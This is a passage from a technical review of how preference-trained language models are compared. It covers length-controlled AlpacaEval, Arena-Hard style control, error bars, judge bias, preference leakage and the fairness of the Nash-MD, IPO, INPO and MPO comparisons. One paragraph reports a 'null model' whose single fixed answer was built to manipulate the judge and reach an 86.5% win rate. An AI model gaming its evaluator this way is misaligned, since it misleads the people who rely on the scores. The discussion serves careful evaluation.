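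The swap would be hard to detect on any one prompt over three rounds, because sampling error could easily hide its effect. A's win rate rises by less than 2 percentage points, while an estimate of it from five randomly drawn opponents has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

Nash-MD uses the output of a pairwise preference model without first averaging it into a score for each response. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model that chooses between two answers, then training it further on human preferences. Such a model can represent majority cycles among people, but it may also have cycles of its own or favour whichever answer comes first. Nash-MD would then train the policy towards the equilibrium of the preference model's game, even if the people being modelled have no cyclic preferences.

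## How length control and the choice of judge affect win rates

In several examples so far, the equilibrium policy beats the RLHF policy by less than one percentage point. Developers usually measure gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 or Arena-Hard, two benchmarks where a language model compares each response with a fixed opponent's. A gap of several points on these benchmarks can come from the training objective, longer answers, a judge related to the annotator, or chance.

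### AlpacaEval 2.0 and its length adjustment

The 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0 represent what users asked an early chatbot demo. In the procedure that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes, the evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every prompt. The judge, which is also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

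The raw win rate depends heavily on length. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible, and compared the results with those from the ordinary prompt.

| Model | Raw win rate (concise / ordinary / detailed) | LC win rate (concise / ordinary / detailed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3% | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4% | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3% |
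| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6% | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2% |

The length-controlled (LC) win rate comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences. For a model m, an opponent b and a prompt x, the predicted log-odds that m wins are

(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

The first term is the model's overall advantage. In the second, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the opponent's, and s is the standard deviation of d across prompts. Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so doubling an already large difference in length has little effect. The third term accounts for prompts that are harder or easier for the opponent. To get the LC win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds to a probability for each prompt, and average the probabilities.

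Suppose half of a model's answers are 1,000 characters longer than the opponent's and the other half are the same length as the opponent's. Then s is 500, and tanh(d/s) is 0.96 for the longer answers and 0 for the rest. If the model term is −0.4, φ is 1 and the prompt term is zero, the model wins 64% of the comparisons where its answer is longer and 40% of the others. This gives a raw win rate of 52% and an LC win rate of 40%.

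Length control can reverse a ranking. On the March 2024 leaderboard, an open Mistral model trained with DPO and PairRM had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. The Mistral model's answers were almost twice as long as Claude's. After length control, the Mistral model's win rate was 30.0% and Claude's was 40.4%. Across 38 models, length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for that improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07).

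### What the adjustment assumes

In the worked case, the regression can estimate the effect of length because some answers match the opponent's length. If every answer were at least two standard deviations longer, tanh(d/s) would lie between 0.96 and 1, and the length term would be nearly constant. A raw win rate of 64% would fit a strong model that gains nothing from length (LC win rate 64%) almost as well as a weaker model that benefits from it (LC win rate 40%). The regression would have to extrapolate to equal lengths, and the estimated LC win rate would depend on how the regression penalizes large coefficients.

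Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the problem by truncating GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless the full answer was much better than the opponent's and similar in length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the unpenalized regression gave an LC win rate of 25.9% because it attributed most of the losses to short answers. A weak penalty on φ lowered the LC win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

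The adjustment also treats the effect of length as a bias to remove. If a longer answer about the wine stain wins because it includes a necessary step, the regression treats the added length the same way as padding. The adjustment doesn't remove every benefit of asking for detail, which still raises Claude 2.1's LC win rate by 5 points in the table. The extra detail may have made the answers better, or the judge may favour something that accompanies it, such as lists.

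### Arena-Hard and style control

Arena-Hard uses harder, mostly technical prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) built it from 200,000 Chatbot Arena user queries, which they grouped into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt on seven qualities, including specificity and the need for problem-solving. They discarded low-scoring prompts and topics, then drew two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics.

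In the 2024 version, the opponent is an early GPT-4 model and the usual judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge writes its own solution before rating the two answers on a five-point scale, and it rates each pair in both orders. A Bradley-Terry fit converts the ratings into scores. Because every model faces the same opponent, this fit cannot reveal a cycle among the evaluated models.

Style control adds answer length and the density of headers, bold text and lists to the fit as features. In one test, a request for more detail raised the unadjusted score of Llama 3.1 70B from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7. Li, Chiang and colleagues conclude that changing length or formatting cannot inflate the adjusted score. But the adjustment may overcorrect. A request for more formatting barely changed the unadjusted score (44.9), yet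 the adjusted score fell to 34.9.

### How much of a gap could be chance

A benchmark's prompts are a small sample of what people might ask. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as random draws from a much larger population, which gives a standard error for a win rate p over n prompts:

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a win rate near 50% is 1.76 percentage points with 805 prompts and about 2.2 points with Arena-Hard's 500. The first figure is slightly too high if the judge outputs probabilities instead of definite wins and losses. Judging each Arena-Hard pair in both orders gives 1,000 judgments, but treating them as 1,000 separate prompts would understate the error because two judgments of the same answers are not independent.

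When two models are evaluated separately, the standard error of the gap between their win rates is √(1.76² + 1.76²), or about 2.5 points. If the models were equally good, a gap of at least 2 points in either direction would appear about 42% of the time. Detecting a true 2-point gap with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 9,800 prompts.

Two models evaluated on the same prompts allow a more precise comparison, because prompts that are hard for one are often hard for the other. Miller recommends subtracting the two scores on each prompt and calculating the standard error of those differences. If the scores have correlation ρ, the result is

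√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B).

For example, suppose models A and B both beat the opponent on 345 prompts and both lose on 344, while A alone wins on 66 and B alone on 50. A leads by 2 points. The paired standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 2.5 if the two win rates are treated as independent. The lead is 1.5 paired standard errors, so it could easily be chance. If the models had different results on only 64 prompts and A won 40 of them, the same 2-point lead would be about 2 standard errors.

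This analysis needs the judge's verdict on every prompt, which a table of average win rates does not include. The judge could also compare A with B directly, which is especially useful when both models usually lose to the fixed opponent, because their win rates against it can then differ only a little.

Tsai and colleagues explain that the standard error AlpacaEval reports for the LC win rate measures the error of the regression fit, not the uncertainty from sampling prompts. It was at most 0.26 points in their evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are also too small, by 40–60%.

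Comparing more methods raises the chance of finding a false difference. Six methods make 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired analysis to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

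Choosing the best round after seeing the results also inflates its score. If three checkpoints are equally good and their sampling errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Using the same prompts for all three reduces this bias. None of these calculations includes the variation between training runs, which developers can measure only by repeating the training.

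### Adding a length penalty to iterative DPO

Handling length differently during training can move an iterative DPO baseline by several points. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, with a reward model as annotator and the previous round's model as the reference policy. They changed the DPO loss to

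−log σ(β · h + α · (|y_w| − |y_l|)),

where h is the change in the log-odds of the winner over the loser, |y| is the length of a response in tokens, and α is 0.02. If the winner is longer, the second term is positive, so the loss is already lower and training pushes less towards the winner. If the winner is shorter, training pushes harder.

When labels follow Bradley-Terry, the ideal loss is lowest where

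β · h = [r(y_w) − α|y_w|] − [r(y_l) − α|y_l|].

This method is ordinary DPO with the reward r(y) − α|y|. With α = 0.02, 100 extra tokens lower the reward by 2 units. The method still maximizes a reward, but one that includes a length penalty.

The LC win rate rose from 29.4% after the first round to 42.1% after the second and 50.5% after the third. Average length hardly changed, at 2,058, 1,938 and 2,045. A comparison with plain iterative DPO shows that most of the gain in win rate did not come from the penalty.

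| Training | AlpacaEval LC | AlpacaEval raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DPO on the first round's data | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% |
| Three rounds of iterative DPO | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% |

Without the penalty, answers grew to about 5,600, nearly three times as long. The penalty raised the LC win rate by 5 points and lowered the raw win rate by 7. Adding one term to the loss of plain iterative DPO might therefore close a 5-point LC gap with a self-play method. The penalty's 5-point gain is only about two standard errors if the two evaluations are treated as independent, and it comes from one set of training runs.

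The benefit of more rounds also depends on the benchmark. Compared with DPO on the first round's data, three rounds with the penalty raised the LC win rate by 21 points but slightly lowered the Arena-Hard score. The final model matched GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 72.0% to 65.8%. A large LC gain can therefore come from better answers to AlpacaEval's simpler prompts, or from closer agreement with its judge, without a general improvement.

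### A high score from one fixed answer

Tsai and colleagues cite an extreme example from Zheng and colleagues (2025), in which a "null model" that gave the same response to every prompt reached an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Zheng and colleagues had designed the response to manipulate the judge, and it did not address any of the prompts.

Length control doesn't protect against an attack like this, because the regression corrects only for length, not for other errors in the judge's verdicts. Even a very high LC win rate is therefore not proof of quality, so a sample of the answers is worth reading alongside the score. The result doesn't mean that ordinary preference training produces such responses.

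### When the judge is related to the training data

A judge may favour a model that learned from the judge's own outputs or preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They then compared the trained copies in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, using the models that had written the training answers as judges.

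The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average win rate under both judges, as a percentage of that average. The score for a pair is the mean over its two students. For example, if two students are evenly matched and GPT-4o's student wins 62% of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 38% with Gemini, its average is 50%. The 12-point excess gives a score of 24%.

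The average score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for those of Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for those of GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students followed the same pattern. All the large scores involved Gemini, so the effect depends on which two judges are compared. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case swapping one for the other would not reveal a bias they share.

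The score also depends on how close the relationship is. For GPT-4o and Gemini students, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they were from older series in the same families. But it was still 19–22% when the training data came from an intermediate model that had learned from the judge's answers.

The most relevant result for self-play and iterative DPO comes from an experiment in which Li, Sun and colleagues first trained Mistral on human-written answers, then sampled two responses to each prompt and had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them. DPO on these choices gave a leakage score of 5.2%, or about 2.6 points of win rate for evenly matched students. Leakage therefore appears much weaker when a model learns only from the judge's preferences instead of imitating its answers. But 2.6 points is as large as some gaps between methods,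 and the experiment used only one round of training, whereas developers often use several.

If two methods use the same annotator, both may benefit from leakage, and comparing them cancels some of that benefit. The method that fits the annotator's preferences more closely could still gain more. Adding the judge's own answers to the training pairs, as the practical version of DNO can, brings training closer to imitating the judge.

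The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time, so the students had picked up distinctive patterns. In a separate test, rewriting the answers to neutralize their style lowered the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Much of the leakage therefore seems to come from style and formatting.

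### Judges that prefer their own answers

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other models as reference judges to separate bias from quality, and finds that answer style and the judge's post-training data both affect the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the dispute over what causes self-preference, including a study in which Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to uncertainty about difficult prompts.

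AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent, so any self-preference lowers every other model's win rate. If the bias is equally strong against two training methods, their order should not change, but a method whose answers resemble GPT-4 Turbo's could still have an advantage.

### Would another judge give the same ranking?

Dubois and colleagues ranked five chat models using GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges. All three judges produced the same order, but the gaps between models varied. Mistral Large led an older GPT-4 model by 2.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 7.7 with Claude, and by 11.2 with Mistral Large itself. The order could stay the same because some of the models were far apart in quality. Two versions of one model trained with similar methods are much less likely to differ that much.

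Li, Chiang and colleagues used four judges to rank 20 models on Arena-Hard and compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation was 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 for Llama 3 70B. The choice of judge therefore affected the order even among models of varying quality. Combining GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini gave the highest correlation, 0.965, and reduced GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards OpenAI's models.

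A panel of judges helps less if its members share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, also compared human and model ratings of verbosity. The model judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with response length in words or characters, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The ratings measured verbosity rather than quality, but the difference suggests that model judges track raw length more closely than people do. Switching from one model judge to another may therefore leave length bias in place.

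Both ranking tests used finished chat models, so they provide little evidence about whether self-play would keep a lead of a few points over iterative DPO. Even changing the opponent can change how training methods rank. In the DNO re-implementation by Tsai and colleagues, offline DPO had a lower LC win rate than the first two rounds of DNO when the opponent was GPT-4o, but a higher one when the opponent was an older GPT-4 model.

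### How researchers treat these benchmarks in 2026

By 2026, researchers treat the judge as part of the experiment. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), for example, systematically varies the judge's model family to measure its effect. Tsai and colleagues interpret a high LC win rate as evidence of what a particular judge prefers, not of quality in general. They note that GPT-4o, the judge in their 2024 experiments, is no longer among the strongest available. They also note that scores obtained with a different judge or opponent can't be compared with the public leaderboard.

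They also point out that a small model can outscore a much larger one without a better algorithm. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with SimPO, an offline method that doesn't use a preference game, reached an LC win rate of 44.7% on the public leaderboard, compared with 34.4% for the standard 70-billion-parameter version. They think the most important additions to their own results would include a judge from outside the GPT family, an independent benchmark and comparisons at matched length.

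Re-judging saved answers requires no new training. In 2024, Li, Chiang and colleagues estimated that evaluating one model costs about $10 on AlpacaEval and $20 on Arena-Hard.

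## Published comparisons by the authors of equilibrium methods

By the end of 2024, the developers of Nash-MD, online IPO, INPO and MPO had each compared their method with one that maximizes a reward. They trained models with between 770 million and 8 billion parameters, and newer models have since surpassed the models that judged them, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the design of the comparisons still matters. A lead over the baseline is evidence for seeking the equilibrium only if both methods used the same annotator and were tuned similarly, and if the judge was unlikely to favour either one.

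### Nash-MD on summarization

Munos and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. They used 92,820 human comparisons to train two 3-billion-parameter models, a preference model for the game and a Bradley-Terry reward model for the RLHF baseline. Every policy started from the same fine-tuned model and trained for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

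The researchers varied the weight on the reference policy in Nash-MD's blended opponent. A weight of 0 is plain self-play, and a weight of 1 is training against the reference policy alone.

| Weight on the reference policy | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

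Plain self-play lost to RLHF by 48.9% to 51.1%, which is within the margin of error. The best blend won 59.8% of its comparisons with RLHF. Picking the best of six blends after seeing the results inflates this figure a little, but if all six had been equal to RLHF, sampling error would have put the highest at only about 51.4%.

The variation between training runs is a bigger concern. As the weight rises from 0.125 to 0.5, the win rate is 59.8%, 51.9%, 56.1% and then 50.1%. The drop at 0.25 is about five standard errors, and the theory doesn't explain it. Two runs with nearly the same settings may have produced different policies by chance. With only one model per setting, it is unclear how much of the 9.8-point lead over 50% a second run would reproduce.

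Munos and colleagues also scored the policies with the preference model used to train the Nash-MD ones. Plain self-play beat RLHF 74.1% to 25.9%, although PaLM 2, an outside judge, had rated the two level. Some of the gap may come from the KL penalty, which this score includes and PaLM 2's does not. But the coefficient was only 0.008, so the penalty could explain the whole gap only if RLHF's KL divergence from the reference policy was about 31 higher than self-play's. Much of the gap more likely arose because self-play was trained on this preference model's judgments, while RLHF was trained on a different model's.

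The choice of opponent can also change how the policies rank. Against the model that all the policies started from, RLHF won 99.0% of comparisons and the best blend won 98.2%, even though the blend beats RLHF in direct comparison.

PaLM 2's verdicts contain almost no cycles. The best blend beat every other policy of the 14 in the study. The only cycles are among four nearly tied policies, and no win rate in those cycles exceeds 51.2%. For example, RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat a policy with averaged parameters 51.2% of the time, and that policy beat RLHF 51.0% of the time. Averages over many prompts can hide cycles on individual prompts, but these results give no reason to attribute the best blend's lead to intransitive preferences.

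Munos and colleagues write that a fair comparison is difficult because the two sides rely on different learned models, and that they did not set out to show that either approach is superior. On held-out human comparisons, the preference model's accuracy peaked at about 78% and the reward model's at about 76%. Two models with similar accuracy can still have different weaknesses, which matter because training pushes a policy towards whatever its learned model scores highly. The researchers also tuned the two sides by different amounts, trying five KL coefficients for RLHF, and four for the game along with nine weights for the blend. They did not adjust the results for length.

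### Online IPO against online DPO

Calandriello and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with policies and annotators of the same sizes. They trained on prompts from XSum, a collection of news articles, and tuned each method separately. The most useful baseline is online DPO, because it differs from online IPO only in its loss. For each prompt, both methods sampled two new summaries from the current policy and used the same preference model to compare them.

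Online DPO's loss also had a finite optimum, because it weighted both possible outcomes by their predicted probabilities. If the preference model gave one summary a 70% chance of winning, the loss counted it as the winner with weight 0.7 and as the loser with weight 0.3.

The researchers trained each method with three random seeds. For each pair of methods, they had PaLM 2 compare every seed of one with every seed of the other, using 2,000 prompts per comparison. IPO-MD is online IPO with summaries sampled from Nash-MD's blended policy, and SLiC is a variant of DPO with a different loss.

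| Method | Win rate against online DPO | Win rate against reward-based RL |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 77.8% |
| Nash-MD | 48.0% | 72.9% |
| SLiC | 50.7% | 72.8% |
| Online DPO | – | 72.7% |

Online IPO's lead over online DPO is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard deviation across the nine comparisons was 3.8 points. If most of that variation comes from differences between seeds, the standard error of the average is a little over 2 points. The lead of 10.8 points over an even split is about five times that standard error.

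The comparison with reinforcement learning on a reward is much less even. Calandriello and colleagues tried six KL coefficients for the RL model and kept the one that did best against the starting model after 10,000 steps. For each of the other methods, they tried five coefficients and checkpoints up to 30,000 steps, and kept the combination that did best against that fixed RL model. The other methods therefore had more candidates, could train for longer, and were selected for beating this particular opponent. Online DPO, which also assumes Bradley-Terry, beat the RL model 72.7% of the time under the same selection rule, so a large win over the RL model is not evidence that the game formulation is better.

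Tuning may also explain why Nash-MD did better here, and Munos and colleagues suggest it as a reason why the two sets of results disagree. With the same blend weight and KL coefficient, Nash-MD beat the RL baseline 59.8% of the time in their study and 72.9% of the time in this one. The second group also tuned the learning rate and picked the best checkpoint.

Nash-MD tied with online DPO, while two other methods based on the same game beat online DPO by 10 points. Aiming at an equilibrium was therefore not enough to beat online DPO. Calandriello and colleagues suggest that Nash-MD's gradient can be noisier because it updates the probability of only one summary in a pair, while online IPO updates both. Online DPO also updates both, so this could explain why online IPO beat Nash-MD but not why it beat online DPO.

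The tuned coefficients suggest that the two losses had similar targets. The candidate values for both methods were 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, and the best were τ = 1 for online IPO and β = 5 for online DPO. For small reward gaps, the two solutions match when β = 4τ, and 5 is the candidate closest to 4. With two responses and Bradley-Terry preferences, the ideal IPO policy would beat the ideal DPO policy by at most about 0.2 percentage points at these settings, and would lose to it when the reward gap is large. The difference between the ideal policies therefore doesn't explain a lead of 10.8 points.

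There is also reason to doubt that online IPO reached the equilibrium. With τ = 1, the equilibrium can make a summary at most e (about 2.7) times as probable as it is under the reference policy, so its win rate against any opponent is at most 2.7 times the reference policy's. For the equilibrium to beat the RL model 79.1% of the time, the reference policy would have to beat the RL model at least 29% of the time. In the similar experiment by Munos and colleagues, the starting model beat RLHF only 1% of the time.

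If the starting model was nearly as weak here, the trained policy had moved much further from it than the equilibrium allows. The code may have scaled the loss differently from the published formula, the evaluation may have sampled only the most probable summaries, or training may have stopped before it converged. Whatever the reason, the result is good evidence that online IPO worked better than online DPO in this setting, but weak evidence that the equilibrium was responsible. Calandriello and colleagues infer from the win rates that online IPO and IPO-MD were closer to a Nash optimum than the other methods, but under a Bradley-Terry model, any policy with better summaries would also beat the rest.

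They limit their own conclusions to summarization with a small model, and say that a general chat model would need further experiments.

### INPO with two annotators

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested INPO on general instructions in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had learned only from example answers, and trained it for three rounds. In each round, the annotator picked the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

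Their most informative design choice was to run both INPO and iterative DPO with each of two annotators, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a preference model.

| Annotator and method | AlpacaEval LC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Reward model, iterative DPO | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Reward model, INPO | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Preference model, iterative DPO | 28.5% | 29.6% |
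| Preference model, INPO | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO led iterative DPO on AlpacaEval by 14.1 points when the annotator was a preference model and by 9.3 points when it was a reward model. Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence for general preferences without the Bradley-Terry assumption. But a reward model's choices can never form a cycle, so about two thirds of the 14.1-point lead appeared without any intransitivity in the training data.

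The remaining 4.8 points could easily be chance, because they are a difference between two differences and have a standard error of about 3.3 points if the four evaluations are independent. On Arena-Hard the pattern is reversed, and INPO's lead is larger with the reward model (10.5 points) than with the preference model (8.2). The experiment is therefore no clear evidence that INPO benefits more than iterative DPO from an annotator that can express cycles. Both methods generally scored higher with the preference model, perhaps just because it was the more accurate annotator.

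The 9.3-point lead is about four standard errors, too large to be explained by sampling error in the prompts. It is also larger than the 5 points that a length penalty added to iterative DPO in the experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues. Something about INPO produced a model whose answers GPT-4 Turbo preferred.

Differences in tuning could explain INPO's reported gain over iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues searched over five step sizes for INPO. For iterative DPO they followed its developers' published code and procedure, and they describe no similar search. The baseline may still be reasonably well tuned, especially as the starting model and the reward model were the same, but INPO had four extra chances to find a good setting. If they chose among the five step sizes using AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard scores, INPO's reported scores would also be slightly too high.

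The loss is another candidate. INPO minimizes

(h − η/2)²,

where h is the log-odds of the winner over the loser, relative to a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. In the notation used here, the chosen settings are η = 200 and τ ≈ 0.0017. The target for h is therefore 100 for every pair, however close the comparison was, and the blend gives the reference policy a weight of one third.

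As in online IPO, a uniform target works if pairs are drawn at random from the current policy, because a response's wins and losses push it in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss on random pairs gives the exact update based on average win rates.

The INPO experiments broke that condition by training on only the best and worst of eight responses, and only when the best beat the worst in a direct comparison. This left out middling responses, so the loss no longer recovered the average win rates. In practice, INPO trains on winner-loser pairs, much like iterative DPO, but with a squared loss and a blended reference.

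The squared loss can still change the result. In DPO, the gradient from a pair shrinks once the policy clearly favours the winner. In INPO, it stays near full strength for much longer, because the target is 100 and a change of 10 in the log-odds covers only a tenth of the distance. INPO may therefore have moved further from the starting model in the same number of steps. Measuring each final model's KL divergence from the starting model would help to test this explanation, as would running DPO with a smaller β, and neither test requires intransitive preferences.

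Zhang and colleagues also tried INPO without the KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model. The LC win rate fell from 37.6% to 35.4% with the reward model, and from 42.6% to 41.6% with the preference model. They describe the penalty's benefit as clear, and it was consistent across three benchmarks, but each of these two drops is smaller than one standard error. Without the penalty, INPO still led iterative DPO by 7.1 and 13.1 points, so most of its lead did not depend on seeking the equilibrium of the KL-penalized game.

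The convergence theorem gives little support at these settings. Its bound on the KL divergence from the equilibrium grows with 1/τ² and is still in the millions after three rounds. It also assumes a step size that shrinks over time, while the experiments used a constant one. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the losses of standard iterative methods during learning can grow exponentially with 1/τ, and 1/τ is 600 in INPO's experiment. The cause is poor exploration, since a policy that learns only from its own samples may rarely produce the responses that are most useful to compare.

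Nan and colleagues propose adding a supervised training term and an opponent that deliberately explores, and develop a practical version for language models. The exponential result is a worst case and doesn't mean INPO explored badly. Iterative DPO also learns from its own samples, so a fair test of a new exploration method would need to give iterative DPO the same extra exploration.

INPO's lead over iterative DPO shrank when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model that had already been through preference training. Iterative DPO reached an LC win rate of 35.4% and INPO 41.8%, so the lead fell from 14.1 points to 6.4. On Arena-Hard it fell from 8.2 points to 5.4, which is less than two standard errors.

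The researchers suggest that the earlier training left less room for improvement. That is consistent with the starting scores, but almost all of the change in the gap between the two methods came from the baseline, iterative DPO. Starting from the stronger model, iterative DPO finished 6.9 points higher on AlpacaEval than it had when starting from the weaker one, while INPO finished 0.8 points lower. Part of INPO's original lead may therefore reflect a DPO run that could have scored higher.

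The differences were much smaller on other benchmarks. When training started from the weaker model, the average over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following was 58.8 for iterative DPO and 60.0 for INPO. Most of that difference came from the tests of truthfulness and of following explicit instructions. When training started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, INPO's average was 57.9, compared with 57.8 before training. The score for following explicit instructions fell from 47.6 to 42.6 with INPO and to 41.5 with iterative DPO.

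Comparisons with larger models are another reason for caution. The best INPO model scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval (42.6% to 40.5%) but much lower on Arena-Hard (37.8% to 60.4%). GPT-4 Turbo judged both. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled, but Zhang and colleagues do not report raw win rates or response lengths, so readers can't check how much the adjustment changed the scores. The Arena-Hard figures are not adjusted for length or style.

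### MPO and the moving reference

MPO trains a policy against a fixed copy of itself, penalizes it for moving away from that copy, and periodically replaces the copy with the current policy. This procedure is meant to reach the equilibrium of the game that has no KL penalty. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) first tested MPO on safety, training Gemma 2B for three rounds.

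The MPO paper compares MPO with a version without self-play that trained on the same number of prompts. One evaluation used a cost model, which gives lower scores to safer answers. In the other, GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of the starting model.

| Model | Cost on PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost on HH-Harmless | GPT-4o: win / lose / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
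| MPO, one round | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8 / 21.7 / 26.5% |
| MPO, three rounds | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5 / 9.6 / 10.9% |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1 / 15.7 / 54.2% |

Self-play produces a large gain, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained without it risks overfitting to its opponent. But the version without self-play tied with the starting model in more than half of GPT-4o's comparisons, which suggests that it had changed little. A fixed opponent could produce this pattern even under Bradley-Terry, because win rates level off once the policy nearly always wins.

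Wang and colleagues also found that MPO did much worse when the reference policy stayed fixed. They attribute the difference to MPO converging towards the equilibrium of the original game when the reference moves. But a moving reference also weakens the KL penalty, as it does in iterative DPO. One could separate the two explanations by keeping the reference fixed and lowering the penalty until the policy moved as far as it does with a moving reference, or by running iterative DPO with a moving reference and the same annotator.

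The safety evaluations also have weaknesses. The preference model used to train MPO was right on only 42.3% of the difficult chat comparisons in RewardBench, worse than guessing, although it scored 81.4% on safety. The cost model was not used in training, but it was built from the same family of safety data as part of the preference model's training set, so the two may share labels. GPT-4o was told to put harmlessness first but also to rate the level of detail, which may have favored longer answers, and the win rates are not corrected for length.

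In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues compared MPO with PPO and iterative DPO, using Llama 3 8B and four rounds. They gave all three methods the same starting model and training prompts, and tested them on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that combines real user queries with questions from existing tests. MPO learned from a preference model, while the baselines learned from a reward model trained on the same comparisons.

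The baselines ran mostly on the default settings of two public software packages. The researchers matched the maximum response length, and for PPO also the batch size and a learning rate, but they report no tuning of either baseline. Any lead for MPO could therefore come from the equilibrium, the annotator or the settings. The INPO experiment was more informative because both methods used both annotators.

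On a separate set of six difficult benchmarks, MPO's average score rose only from 33.16 to 33.95 over the four rounds. Scores for general reasoning improved, but scores on a test of multi-step reasoning over stories fell from 42.32 to 40.87. Preference training often leaves the abilities these benchmarks measure unchanged, so the small gain is only weak evidence against MPO. However, the large win rates on safety do not show a general improvement.

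### How comparable the two sides were

Among the comparisons here with a reward-based method, only online IPO against online DPO used similar annotators, sampling and tuning for both methods. INPO against iterative DPO is the next best controlled, because readers can compare results that used the same annotator. In the table's last column, a "separate" judge is one that did not annotate the training data, though it may share training data or preferences with the annotator.

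| Comparison | Same annotator? | Same sample count? | Similar tuning? | Separate judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD and RLHF (Munos and colleagues) | No: preference model and reward model | No: same steps, but two summaries per prompt instead of one | Partly: more settings for Nash-MD | Yes: PaLM 2 |
| Online IPO and online DPO (Calandriello and colleagues) | Yes | Yes per step, though the best checkpoint could differ | Yes | Yes: PaLM 2 |
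| Online IPO and reward-based RL (Calandriello and colleagues) | No: preference model and reward model | No: up to 30,000 steps, against 10,000 | No: selection favoured online IPO | Yes: PaLM 2 |
| INPO and iterative DPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, with each of two annotators | Probably: both followed the same published workflow | No: a search over step sizes for INPO only | Yes: GPT-4 Turbo |
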